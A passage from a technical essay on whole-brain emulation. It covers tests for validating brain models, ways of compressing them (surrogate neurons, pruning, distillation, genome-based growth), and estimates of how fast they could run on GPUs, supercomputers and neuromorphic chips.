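Wormuth's project comes closest to the strongest test, because he asked whether the model would learn to survive. A model can learn from a signal to its dopamine neurons only if it has a rule by which dopamine changes its synapses. In a model with frozen weights, the signal would make some neurons fire, and then its effect would fade. Even if the score rose, he would have to show that the improvement came from the model's own synapses, not from an outside training program or changed control settings.

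A better test would copy an experiment that researchers already do with real flies. If a fly receives an electric shock whenever it smells a certain odour, it soon avoids that odour. Modellers could stimulate the matching smell and punishment neurons together, let the synapses change by the model's own rules, and then present the odour alone. They would need two controls, one with shocks at times unrelated to the odour, which should produce little or no avoidance, and one with the synapses frozen. A convincing model would also learn and forget about as fast as a fly.

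Eon's fly could not pass this test because, as Andregg acknowledges, it cannot form long-term memories. This limits a model of a fly less than it would limit a model of a larger animal. Mineault notes that brain wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely determines a fly's behavior, while learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A frozen model that reproduced most of a fly's behavior would therefore be weak evidence that the same method would work for a mouse or a person.

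### What a pass must show before compression

A compressed model learns to imitate the detailed one, so it will copy the detailed model's mistakes along with everything else. Before paying for compression, the builder should therefore want evidence that the detailed model is right about whatever the smaller one is supposed to keep. For a model that is meant to preserve a brain's working dynamics, a pass should meet the following conditions:

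- The modellers publish their predictions before anyone does the experiments.
- The experiments include kinds of interference that the modellers did not use in fitting.
- The model's errors are not much larger than the differences between repeated trials in the same animal.
- The real wiring does clearly better than wiring shuffled within cell types, after equal tuning.
- If there is a body, its controller stays the same in every comparison, and a short script in place of the brain does clearly worse.

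No published whole-brain model appears to meet all of these conditions. Shiu's feeding results come closest, but they cover only a few simple behaviours.

If the builder only wants a good layout for an artificial network, it would be enough to show that a network with the animal's wiring learns a useful task faster, or with less computation, than a randomly wired one with the same number of connections per neuron. The model would not have to behave like the animal, but the builder could no longer count on it having any of the animal's abilities without training.

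A model that is supposed to become a researcher would also have to pass the learning test, over days as well as minutes. If the builder added a learning method only after compression, tests on the original model would not show whether that method worked.

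## Compressing a brain model into something cheaper

A single detailed human brain model that could learn would nearly fill a supercomputer's memory, so anyone who wants many copies needs a smaller model that does the same things. A builder with a working emulation could replace its neurons with ones that need less computation, delete connections, or train a smaller network to imitate it. Other proposals skip the detailed model and either train a network on recordings of a living brain or grow a brain in simulation from its genome. Researchers have had some success compressing single neurons, but nobody has compressed an emulation of a whole brain because no validated one exists.

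### Why large savings should be possible

The main argument rests on the 14,000-fold gap between earlier estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain with five-compartment neurons and Carlsmith's figure for the same cognitive work. If both estimates are right, event-driven computation would reduce the compute needed for the simulation by a factor of about 44, and compression would have to reduce it by a further factor of 320.

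Brains are also probably wasteful, because evolution had to build them out of cells and chemistry, and because much of their activity controls the body and contributes little to abstract thought.

The estimates suggest that some program could do a brain's work with less computation, but they don't show how to derive that program from a brain model, and it might have little in common with the brain. A compressed model that keeps a person's way of thinking would also keep some of the brain's inefficiency. The estimates also concern arithmetic, whereas memory is the tighter limit on a brain model.

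### Replacing each neuron with a small network

A surrogate is an artificial neural network that imitates a detailed neuron model. To make one, researchers feed random input spikes to the detailed model, record its output, and train the network to predict that output from the same input.

The best-known surrogate appears in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023), a thesis that reprints a 2021 study by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained networks on more than 200 hours of simulated activity from a detailed model of a rat's large pyramidal neuron (pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex). Given the recent input spikes, each network had to predict the neuron's voltage and whether it would fire, for every millisecond.

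The team scored each network by the probability that it would rank a millisecond with a spike above one without, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows networks that scored above 0.99. A layer is one stage of calculation, whose results feed the next.

| Neuron model to imitate | Network | Input history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | a single unit | 80 ms | 0.997 |
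| Pyramidal neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.991 |
| Complete pyramidal neuron | 7 layers of 128 units | 153 ms | 0.991 |

An artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate the complete neuron, mainly because of the neuron's NMDA receptors, a type of channel found at excitatory synapses. The current through an NMDA receptor lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses also affect. The effect of one input therefore depends on where and when the others arrive.

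These scores look better than they are because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second and its surrogate wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2 percent of the remaining milliseconds, the surrogate produces about two false spikes for every real one.

Human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares cells from the upper layers of human and rat cortex. Artificial networks with 128 units per layer scored lower on the human cells at every network depth tested, because human cells have larger, more complex dendrites and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

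#### Whether surrogates save computation

Beniaguev reports that the surrogate ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed neuron, but he did not compare the two systematically, and part of the gain came from running the surrogate on graphics processors. Counting the arithmetic is less encouraging. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) reports that networks of this type have millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A surrogate with just one million parameters, each used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, needs 2 billion FLOP/s.

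The same study proposes a much smaller substitute, the ELM neuron, whose internal variables fade at different speeds, as a neuron's own state does. It matched the same pyramidal cell with a few thousand parameters. The table uses 5,000 parameters for the ELM neuron and estimates the detailed neuron's computation by scaling up that of the five-compartment model, so all its figures are rough.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | 86 billion neurons |
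|---|---|---|
| 5 compartments | 3.45 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| ELM surrogate | 10 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 compartments | 700 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seven-layer surrogate | 2 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ |

On these figures the seven-layer surrogate needs more arithmetic than the neuron it replaces. It can still run faster, because graphics processors are good at doing the same multiplications for many neurons at once. The ELM neuron needs about 70 times less arithmetic than a thousand-compartment neuron but three times more than a five-compartment one, so it is useful only if the brain model needs the finer detail. Some brain models don't need it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a 230,000-neuron model of mouse visual cortex in which about 50,000 neurons were detailed, and a version made entirely of point neurons gave consistent results.

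In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) measured the speedups from surrogates and from hardware separately. They timed simulations of a tenth of a second of activity in 5,000 unconnected pyramidal neurons, extrapolating some of the longer times. Standard software would need about a week on one ordinary processor. The surrogates took 15 minutes on an ordinary processor and 12 seconds on a graphics processor. The surrogates therefore made the simulation about 700 times faster, and the graphics processor made it another 75 times faster. At 12 seconds, the simulation was still 120 times slower than real time.

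Accuracy was a bigger problem. Their surrogate predicts each voltage partly from the voltages just before it. When the team supplied the true earlier voltages, its predictions correlated at 0.999 with the detailed model's. When it worked from its own earlier predictions, as it would in any real use, it reproduced only 67 percent of the neuron's spikes, and about a third of the spikes it produced were false. In a connected network, each error would reach thousands of other neurons.

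A surrogate also represents a neuron in only one chemical state. Oláh and colleagues shifted the voltage at which a potassium channel opens in a simple neuron, then retrained the last layers of its surrogate for ten minutes to capture the effect. That is quick for one change, but neuromodulators alter many channels in many combinations while the brain is running. A builder would have to give the surrogate the chemical state as an input and train it on all the combinations that matter.

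Learning is less of an obstacle. Beniaguev suggests that plasticity would act mainly on the first layer, where the synapses are, while the deeper layers stay fixed. But some forms of plasticity change the excitability of a whole branch or cell, and modelling those might require changing the deeper layers too. Neurons of the same type can share one set of deeper layers, but each still needs its own synaptic strengths, so surrogates don't relieve the shortage of memory.

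### Deleting synapses and merging neurons

To save memory, a builder has to store fewer synapses or less information about each one. Many synapses are weak and a few are strong, so the obvious step is to delete the weakest. One rough estimate is that deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent would reduce memory two- to tenfold. Nobody has tested this on a biologically detailed brain model.

The two ends of that range carry very different risks. Suppose the natural logarithm of synaptic strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The weakest fraction p of the synapses then accounts for this share of the total strength:

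share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weakest half accounts for 16 percent of the total, but the weakest 90 percent accounts for 61 percent. Deleting half the synapses might therefore be a moderate disturbance, while deleting 90 percent would remove most of a typical neuron's input. The builder could strengthen the remaining synapses to compensate, but the neuron would then respond to fewer sources. Deletion is riskier still in a model that has to learn, since a synapse that is weak today may be one that learning would have strengthened.

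Cutting each stored number from 32 bits to 16 saves less than half the memory. A synapse shrinks from 16 bytes to about 10, because the program must also record which neuron the synapse connects to, and that address can't be rounded. Rounding can also stop learning. A 16-bit number holds about three decimal digits, so an increase of 0.01 percent is lost. After a thousand such increases a synapse should be about 10 percent stronger, but its stored value would be unchanged. The program would have to keep the learned values at higher precision, which reduces the saving.

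Merging neurons saves far more. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes models in which a single equation represents the combined activity of hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. At one equation per million neurons, a human brain would take 86,000 equations. A desktop computer can solve models of this kind, and they have helped researchers understand how activity is coordinated across the brain.

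These models discard too much to copy a mind, though. In a group of 1,000 neurons, the sight of one friend might activate the first hundred and the sight of another the second hundred. The group's average activity would be the same in both cases, so a merged model could not represent the difference. It would also lose memories that depend on which neurons fire.

### Distilling a running emulation

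Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger model, the teacher. Machine-learning engineers often use it to make large networks cheaper. With a brain emulation as the teacher, the builder could work region by region:

1. Choose a region with relatively few connections to the rest of the brain.
2. Run the emulation and record the spikes that enter and leave the region.
3. Train a student to produce the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones.
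4. Put the student in the region's place, run the whole model, and compare it with the original.
5. Retrain the student on the situations in which the two diverge.

*Functional Connectome* (2022) reports a small-scale test of the third step, in which a separate student network learns to map the same inputs to the same outputs as artificial circuits with some biologically plausible features. A repeat of the experiment used a more realistic model of circuits in the hippocampal formation. Both sets of circuits were models, so the work tests the training procedure, not whether a student network can stand in for part of a real brain.

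The fourth step is likely to be the hardest. Once a student is in place, its mistakes change the activity of the rest of the brain, which then sends it inputs unlike those it was trained on. The surrogate neurons of Oláh and colleagues had the same problem when they ran on their own predictions. Errors also add up across regions. If 100 students each responded correctly 99 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all 100 would be right only 37 percent of the time.

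#### Spikes or behaviour

The builder could instead treat the emulation as a black box and train one student on its speech and actions. This is simpler because the builder doesn't have to divide the brain into regions, but it gives the student far less information.

Consider a neuron that fires at random, once a second on average. In any given millisecond it fires with probability p = 0.001, and observing whether it does so yields

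H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.011 bits

or about 11 bits a second. For 86 billion independent neurons, that comes to roughly 10¹² bits a second. Speech at 150 words a minute, with about 10 bits per word, yields 25. The spikes therefore carry up to 40 billion times as much information. Real neurons often fire together, which reduces the total, but even if 99.9 percent of it were redundant, the ratio would still be 40 million.

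At 25 bits a second, speech would take about 1,270 years to supply one bit for each parameter of a trillion-parameter student. The builder could run many copies of the emulation in parallel, or start from a language model that already captures most of what people have in common. The second option takes much less computation, but most of the student's abilities would then come from the language model. The result would resemble the language model trained on a diary, but with much more training data.

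An emulation has one large advantage over a living brain as a source of training data, because the builder can save its state, restart it as often as necessary, change the activity of one neuron and record everything that follows. These experiments would help to rule out student models that give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, which passive recordings often cannot do.

### Seconds of behaviour and years of learning

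Distilling a few seconds of behaviour resembles ordinary distillation, and anyone who could afford the emulation could probably afford to do it. Distilling how a person changes over years would need much more data. A ten-year run of the emulation contains more than 300 million seconds of behaviour, but only one example of how that person changes in ten years. To learn what the changes depend on, the student model would need many such runs with different experiences.

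Those runs would be expensive. One rough estimate puts a real-time human emulation at about $40,000 an hour, even with event-driven computation. At that rate, a year of experience would cost about $350 million. It would also mean putting an emulated person through that year, which raises moral questions.

A less demanding approach is to copy the brain's learning rules and let the student change by itself. This could work for surrogate neurons, which keep the brain's synapses. A student that replaces a whole region may have no synapses that correspond to the brain's, so the rules would have nothing to act on. The builder could instead train it to imitate the region's learning as well, by giving both the same inputs for hours or days and comparing how their later responses change. The builder could also use a standard machine-learning method, with the same risk of overwriting old knowledge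 as in an uncompressed model.

Any test of a compressed researcher should therefore include a period of learning. The builder could teach the emulation and the student an unfamiliar technique for a month, then give both new problems that require it. A student that matched the emulation on the first day but fell behind by the thirtieth would have copied what the person knew but not the person's ability to learn.

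### Training on recordings without a wiring map

If a network can learn from an emulation's spikes, it can also learn from a living brain's, and the builder would need neither a connectome nor an emulation. Eric Wang and colleagues published a leading example, a model of mouse visual cortex, in *Nature* in 2025. They recorded neurons in several mice watching videos and trained one network to predict the responses. The network adapted to a new mouse with little extra training, and it predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as noise patterns. It also predicted some anatomical features of the neurons, so their activity evidently carries some information about structure.

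Visual cortex is a favourable case because the experimenter chooses the video and so knows much of the input. A region involved in planning or memory receives most of its input from other parts of the brain, where experimenters are recording few neurons. A network trained on such a region would have to treat the missing input as noise or guess it from context.

The available recordings are also small. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest in mice follow about a million neurons, around 1 percent of the brain, and the longest in any animal they cover are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than its lifespan. Single-neuron recordings in humans come only from clinical patients and sample tiny volumes of the brain. A model trained on them might predict how some of a person's neurons respond to a picture, but the data would leave out most of what the person knows. For human minds,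 recordings are currently more useful for checking models of small circuits than as a substitute for a scan.

### Growing a brain from its genome

A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data. A map of the brain's wiring is about a million times larger. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of 170 trillion synapses takes about 770 terabytes, without recording the synapses' strengths.

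The genome therefore can only encode rules for growing the brain's connections, not list them, and experience and chance must determine the rest. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It does not apply to the worm, whose 6,200 synapses take about 6 kilobytes to list, while its genome of 100 million letters holds about 25 megabytes.

Zador and colleagues built an artificial version of the bottleneck. Each neuron in a large network receives a short label, and a much smaller network, serving as the genome, computes the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. With 10-bit labels and 50 hidden units, for example, about 1,000 numbers could generate the million connections between two layers of 1,000 neurons. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and without any training of their own, the regenerated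 networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones.

This is good evidence that a short description can pass on useful abilities. But the small network got its rules from training on the task, just as a genome gets its rules from evolution. A builder without those rules would have to evolve them or work them out from biology.

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, proposes the second course. Researchers would simulate proteins, check the results against experiments, and then train a model that runs on less compute to reproduce the simulation. They would combine these protein models into simulated organelles, the working parts of a cell, then build cells from organelles and a developing brain from cells in the same way. The author argues that to learn, an emulation has to model how neurons form and prune connections anyway, so starting from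 the embryo might not be much harder. Each level would also need relatively little data, since millions of identical parts share the same parameters.

The difference between maintaining a brain and building one is larger than the argument implies. In an embryo, cells divide, migrate and send out fibres over long distances, guided by chemical signals from their surroundings. An adult brain does little of this. Small errors in the early stages could also leave whole regions wired wrongly. One commenter on the post points out that current models of biology aren't good enough even to design targeted cancer vaccines, which is easier than simulating an entire organ system.

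Growing a brain, even if it worked, would avoid the scan but would not reduce the computation needed to run the model. The genome is a compressed description of how to build a brain, but the finished brain has as many synapses to store and update as a scanned one. Izhikevich's method of regenerating the wiring from rules would save memory only for connections that learning had not changed. The grown brain would also know as little as a newborn. It would need a body, people to learn from and many years of simulated childhood before it could do research.

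### When compression becomes ordinary machine learning

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition pairs every state of an emulation with exactly one state of the brain. Compression breaks this rule because it discards detail, so that many states of the detailed model become one state of the smaller one. The smaller model may still qualify as an emulation at a coarser level. Let c(X) be the simplified version of a detailed state X, F the detailed model's rule and K the compressed model's rule. The condition is

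c(F(I, X)) = K(I, c(X))

Running the detailed model for one step and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying first and then running the compressed model for one step. The model with merged neurons fails this test if the two friends lead to different thoughts, because both start from the same simplified state and no rule K can predict both outcomes.

In practice the two models will match only approximately, and the builder has to check the match by intervening in both. The possible interventions depend on which parts of the brain still have a counterpart in the compressed model.

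| Compressed model | What still corresponds to the brain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate neurons with the mapped wiring | every neuron and synapse | silence the same neuron in both models |
| Regional students | regions and the fibres between them | silence a region or a bundle of fibres |
| Network trained on recordings | the activity of the recorded neurons | compare responses to new stimuli |
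| Student trained on behaviour | only what the model says and does | compare answers and actions |

The first two can still be emulations at the level of neurons or regions. A student trained only on behaviour is a simulation, however good it is. A network trained on recordings is also a simulation unless further experiments show that its internal causes match the brain's.

The last step is to use the neuron model in a network that doesn't simulate a brain. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds a general-purpose network from ELM neurons, which were designed to imitate pyramidal cells. A typical version has 1,024 of these neurons, which feed back into one another, followed by a smaller layer that reads out their activity. The program assigns each neuron's inputs when it creates the network, without using a connectome, and training sets the rest.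 *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* found that ELM neurons can outperform LSTMs, an older type of network for processing sequences, on tasks that require long-term memory.

Such a network may prove useful to AI developers, but it is ordinary machine learning with more complex units. None of its abilities come from a copied brain, so its builder no longer needs a scan. The builder has to show that the network does more with the same computing power than the ones developers already use.

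## Running a brain model faster than real time

Speed is one of the main attractions of copying a mind into a computer. A scientist who thought a hundred times faster than other people could do a century of thinking in a year. The usual measure is the speed factor, simulated time divided by elapsed time. A model with a speed factor of 10 simulates ten seconds of brain activity every second.

In the measured runs below, only a small brain ran faster than real time, and only when few of its neurons were active. The human-sized run with a known speed was far slower than real time, even though its neurons were very simple. A detailed human model on 20,000 of today's processors might barely reach real time, but only if its software used the hardware much more efficiently than existing brain simulations do.

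### Why signal speed is a poor guide

A popular argument for a speedup in the millions is based on signal speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200 million metres per second. If thinking consisted mostly of waiting for signals to arrive, an electronic brain could be two million times faster.

Messages between processors take much longer than the speed of light suggests. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-sized brain simulation on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, where a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the network. Light would cover more than 200 metres of fibre in that time, so much of the delay probably comes from the electronics. In the simulation, a spike was due at its destination an average of 75.7 steps after the neuron fired. If each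 step was the usual 0.1 milliseconds, the hop was about 7,000 times shorter than the biological delay, which is a large advantage but far less than a factor of two million.

A bigger problem is that the computer must calculate what the neurons do as well as carry signals between them. The neurons in a brain all work at once, each with its own physical machinery, but each processor in a computer has to calculate what millions of neurons do before the model can move on to the next moment.

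### The time available for each step

A step of 0.1 milliseconds is 100 microseconds of simulated time. To run at a speed factor of N, the computer must finish each step, with all its calculation and communication, in

100/N microseconds.

One rough estimate applies this to a human brain model with five-compartment neurons, running on about 20,000 H100s, which are Nvidia graphics processors for AI. Each chip handles 4.3 million of the model's 86 billion neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, so each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do at most about 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second on this kind of work, so updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds.

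| Speed factor | Time for one step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 µs | 89 µs |
| 5 | 20 µs | 9 µs |
| 10 | 10 µs | none |
| 100 | 1 µs | none, and too short for one network hop |

The estimate, made with the help of an AI model, therefore puts the ceiling at about 5. Its arithmetic for the neurons is correct, but it leaves out the time the chips need to fetch synapses from memory.

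The number of chips depends on memory, not arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers and the extra data needed for learning, the synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill 44,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Only 1.6 petabytes fit on 20,000 chips, so the builder would have to delete more than half the synapses. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 40,000 chips, depending mostly on how many synapses the builder deletes.

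A full chip holds about 3.9 billion synapses. If neurons fire once a second on average, about 390,000 synapses receive a spike in each step. Reading and rewriting each one moves about 64 bytes, for a total of 25 megabytes. An H100 can move 3 terabytes a second, so this would take 8 microseconds if the data lay in one continuous block. Scattered reads typically reach only 10 to 30 percent of that rate, which raises the time to 28 to 83 microseconds. Adding 11 microseconds for the neurons gives 39 to 94 microseconds per step, and a speed factor between 1.1 and 2.5. If the neurons fired three times a second, the speed factor would be between 0.4 and 1.1.

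Even these figures assume that the chips do arithmetic at their peak speed, and existing brain simulations run far below it. Feng and colleagues' program sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 percent of its hardware's peak of 2.2 quintillion. At 2 percent of peak, updating the neurons on the H100s would take 570 microseconds, and the model would run at less than a fifth of real time. Simulations of multi-compartment neurons might get closer to peak, because they do more arithmetic for each piece of data fetched from memory. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis that found memory bandwidth and network delays were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model studied.

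### Which assumptions could change

The builder can partly choose the length of the step. One-millisecond steps would allow ten times as long to compute each one. Steps this long can work for simple integrate-and-fire neurons but not for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because the whole spike lasts only about a millisecond. Longer steps would also barely reduce memory traffic, since the same number of spikes would still have to reach the same number of synapses.

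Chips with more memory would make the model cheaper but not faster. If each chip held 288 gigabytes, as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra does, fewer than 6,000 chips could hold the 1.6 petabytes. But each chip would have to update more than three times as many neurons, so it would need to be more than three times as fast to keep the same speed factor.

To gain speed, a builder would spread the model over more chips, leaving much of their memory empty. With 200,000 H100s, each step would take about 1 microsecond for the neurons and 3 to 8 microseconds for the synapses. The model would then run at roughly 10 to 25 times real time, if the network connecting the chips were fast enough.

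When Feng and colleagues moved their human-sized model from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes (the linked computers that make up a supercomputer), it ran about 3.8 times faster, which is 94 percent of the ideal speedup. A model half the size ran only about 1.5 times faster when its nodes were doubled from 9,216 to 18,432, because each node had too little calculation left to keep it busy while messages were travelling.

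Network delay is less of a limit than it appears from the table, because a spike takes time to reach the next neuron in a real brain and the computer does not have to deliver it at once. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips is 1 millisecond, the chips need to exchange spikes only once per simulated millisecond, which is every 1,000/N microseconds of real time at a speed factor of N. At a speed factor of 100, that leaves 10 microseconds, enough for several network hops.

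Feng and colleagues' program uses this slack. It sends urgent spikes first, then sends others early while the processors are calculating. It also bundles spikes going the same way, because the average message is only 357 bytes and the network works best with packets of several thousand. Depending on the test, these methods raised performance by 59 to 262 percent over standard ones. They work less well for connections with very short delays, and some in the model had a delay of a single step. Gap junctions would be harder still, since current passes through them almost instantly.

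The same chips can run either one fast mind or several slow ones. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If one human emulation needs 20,000 of these to run at about real time, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations at that speed, or perhaps 200 at ten times that speed.

### Measured speeds

Some published reports give speed as seconds of computing per simulated second, the inverse of the speed factor, and others give it relative to another simulator. The table converts them all to speed factors.

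| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, few neurons active | 140,000 | 50 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 19 |
| Fly brain, every neuron firing 40 times a second | 140,000 | 50 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.17 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 0.03 |
| Large network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 0.0004 |
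| Human-sized, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 0.008 |
| Human-sized, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported |
| Human cortex-sized, JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | thousands of graphics processors | not reported |

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which reviews older simulations, reports that the K computer, an earlier Japanese machine, took 2,482 seconds, about 41 minutes, to simulate one second. A simulation's speed is hard to interpret without its firing rate. In a simulation of cat visual cortex described in the same review, the slowdown was 643 times the average neuron's firing rate in spikes per second, so at five spikes per second it would run about 3,200 times slower than real time.

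Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of calculation for the LineShine run, but not how many seconds of brain activity it simulated. Their model also simplifies the biology by using integrate-and-fire neurons and generating individual connections at random from brain scans that show only how strongly regions are linked. It keeps synapse strengths fixed because there is too little evidence to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain.

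Even less is known about how fast brain simulations run on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich Research Centre has shown that the machine can run a spiking network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex cautions that matching a brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain. This applies to all the human-sized runs in the table, since nobody has mapped a human brain for them to copy.

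#### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The mouse model is the most detailed of these large simulations, and it represents each neuron as a tree of compartments. It covers only the cortex, with roughly an eighth of a mouse's neurons. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced the work in November 2025, and Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented it at the SC25 supercomputing conference. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), each simulated second takes about 32 seconds to compute.

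That is impressive for so much detail, but adding nodes could speed it up only a little. Nine million neurons on 145,728 nodes is about 62 neurons per node. Each node has 48 processor cores, so if the program spread the work evenly, each core simulated only one or two neurons. To go much faster, programmers would have to split single neurons between cores, simplify the neurons, or write more efficient code. More efficient code looks promising, because the program reached only about 2 percent of Fugaku's peak speed, which SciTechDaily puts at more than 400 quadrillion operations a second.

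Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are now within reach. But he told GeekWire that a successful run does not show that the model is accurate or complete.

### How a fly brain can run fast

The fastest result in the table comes from Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. Each chip has 120 usable cores. Each core stores its synapses in a small memory beside the circuits that use them, and sends a message only when a neuron fires. This design avoids most of the scattered reads from distant memory that slow a graphics processor.

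In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran the fly model of Shiu and colleagues on 12 Loihi 2 chips. They repeated the test in which sugar-sensing neurons activate part of the brain. One simulated second took 54 milliseconds, a speed factor of 19. With time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, it took 12 milliseconds, a speed factor of 81.

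The team describes its system as about 3 to 350 times faster than Brian 2, a program that simulates spiking neurons on ordinary processors. The speedup over real time is smaller, because Brian 2 needed 4.4 seconds to simulate each second of the sugar test. A system 350 times faster than that is about 80 times faster than real time. At the other end of the range, where every neuron fired 40 times a second, Brian 2 needed 14 seconds per simulated second and Loihi 2 needed about 5, which made Loihi 2 nearly three times faster than Brian 2 but about five times slower than real time.

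Activity makes such a difference because each spike is a separate message. In the sugar test, only about 0.3 percent of the neurons fired, and the average across the whole brain was about 0.1 spikes a second. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire at a set rate, the speed changed as follows:

| Average spikes per second | Speed factor, 0.1 ms steps | Speed factor, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
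| 0.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Longer time steps sped up the simulation a lot when few neurons were firing but hardly at all when many were, because processing the spikes then took most of the computing time. The neurons in Shiu's model are silent until stimulated, so a model with the background activity of a real brain would probably run much more slowly than 19 times real time.

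The fast version also depends on frozen weights. Many synapses onto the same neuron have identical weights, so the team stored each weight once and let many incoming connections share it. One neuron had 10,356 inputs, but no neuron needed more than 165 stored entries. If the synapses could learn, their weights would diverge and they could no longer share entries. When the team stored the connections separately, the brain needed 20 chips, and the team still had to cap the number of inputs per neuron at 4,096.

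Wang and colleagues also turned off spike recording when they timed the chips, because recording slows them considerably. That would matter little for a model that only had to move a body, but anyone who wanted to study the model or use its spikes to train a smaller one would need the recordings.

None of this scales easily to a human brain. Hala Point, the large Loihi 2 machine, holds 128 billion synapses, so holding a human brain's 170 trillion would take more than 1,300 such systems. Spikes would then have to travel between cabinets, which would reduce the advantage of keeping everything close together.

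### Analogue chips that run a thousand times faster

BrainScaleS, a family of neuromorphic chips from Heidelberg University, uses small electrical circuits that obey much the same equations as neurons, instead of calculating each neuron's voltage. Wang and colleagues trace it to the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that aimed to simulate whole brains.

The time constant τ of a neuron's membrane is its capacitance divided by its leak conductance:

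τ = C/g

In a typical model neuron, the membrane time constant τ is about 20 milliseconds. A chip can have a capacitor of 2 picofarads that leaks through a conductance of 0.1 microsiemens, which gives a τ of 20 microseconds. The voltage then follows the same curve a thousand times faster. The chip's circuits produce this curve physically instead of calculating it in steps, and all the neurons change at the same time, as they do in a brain. The current generation, BrainScaleS-2, runs at about this speed.

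Gaining speed this way means giving up some size, accuracy and flexibility. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits and about 131,000 synapses, so even a model of the fly brain would need hundreds of chips. Each circuit accepts 256 inputs. Engineers can join circuits to make a neuron that accepts more, but the fly's best-connected neuron would take about 40 of them. Synaptic strengths have only 64 levels, compared with 512 in the Loihi 2 version of the fly model. The neuron equations are largely built into the hardware, so adding a missing process that turned out to matter might require a new chip.

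No two analogue circuits are exactly alike. Engineers measure each one and adjust its settings, but small differences remain. The same brain model would therefore behave slightly differently on another set of chips, making it harder to produce exact copies or compare variants fairly.

Network delay becomes a problem again when many chips are connected. At a thousand times real time, the fly model's 1.8-millisecond delay lasts only 1.8 microseconds, less time than two hops take on LineShine's network. Adjacent chips could exchange signals that quickly, but chips spread over many cabinets to simulate a human brain probably could not. Analogue chips are therefore better suited to running a small circuit through years of simulated experience than to running a large mind quickly.

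### What compression would change

Compression can make a model faster as well as cheaper, but shrinking it is not always enough. Suppose a compressed model uses every one of its stored numbers at every step, as a simple artificial network does. If those numbers take up M bytes, the chips can read B bytes a second, and each step covers a simulated time Δt, then the speed factor cannot exceed

N = Δt · B/M

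An H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If the model fills the chips' memory and each step reads all of it, a step takes at least that long, however many chips there are. With steps that simulate 1 millisecond, the model could run at no more than 1/27 of real time. With 100-millisecond steps, it could reach 3.7 times real time, and spreading it over ten times as many chips would raise the limit to 37 times.

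An event-driven spiking model avoids most of this reading because few of its synapses are active at once. A surrogate or student network without this sparsity could therefore be smaller than the original and still run more slowly. To gain much speed, a compressed model needs to take longer steps or use only a small part of itself at each step. But a model with 100-millisecond steps cannot follow individual spikes. It might still reproduce a person's answers or the average activity of brain regions, but it would no longer emulate individual neurons.

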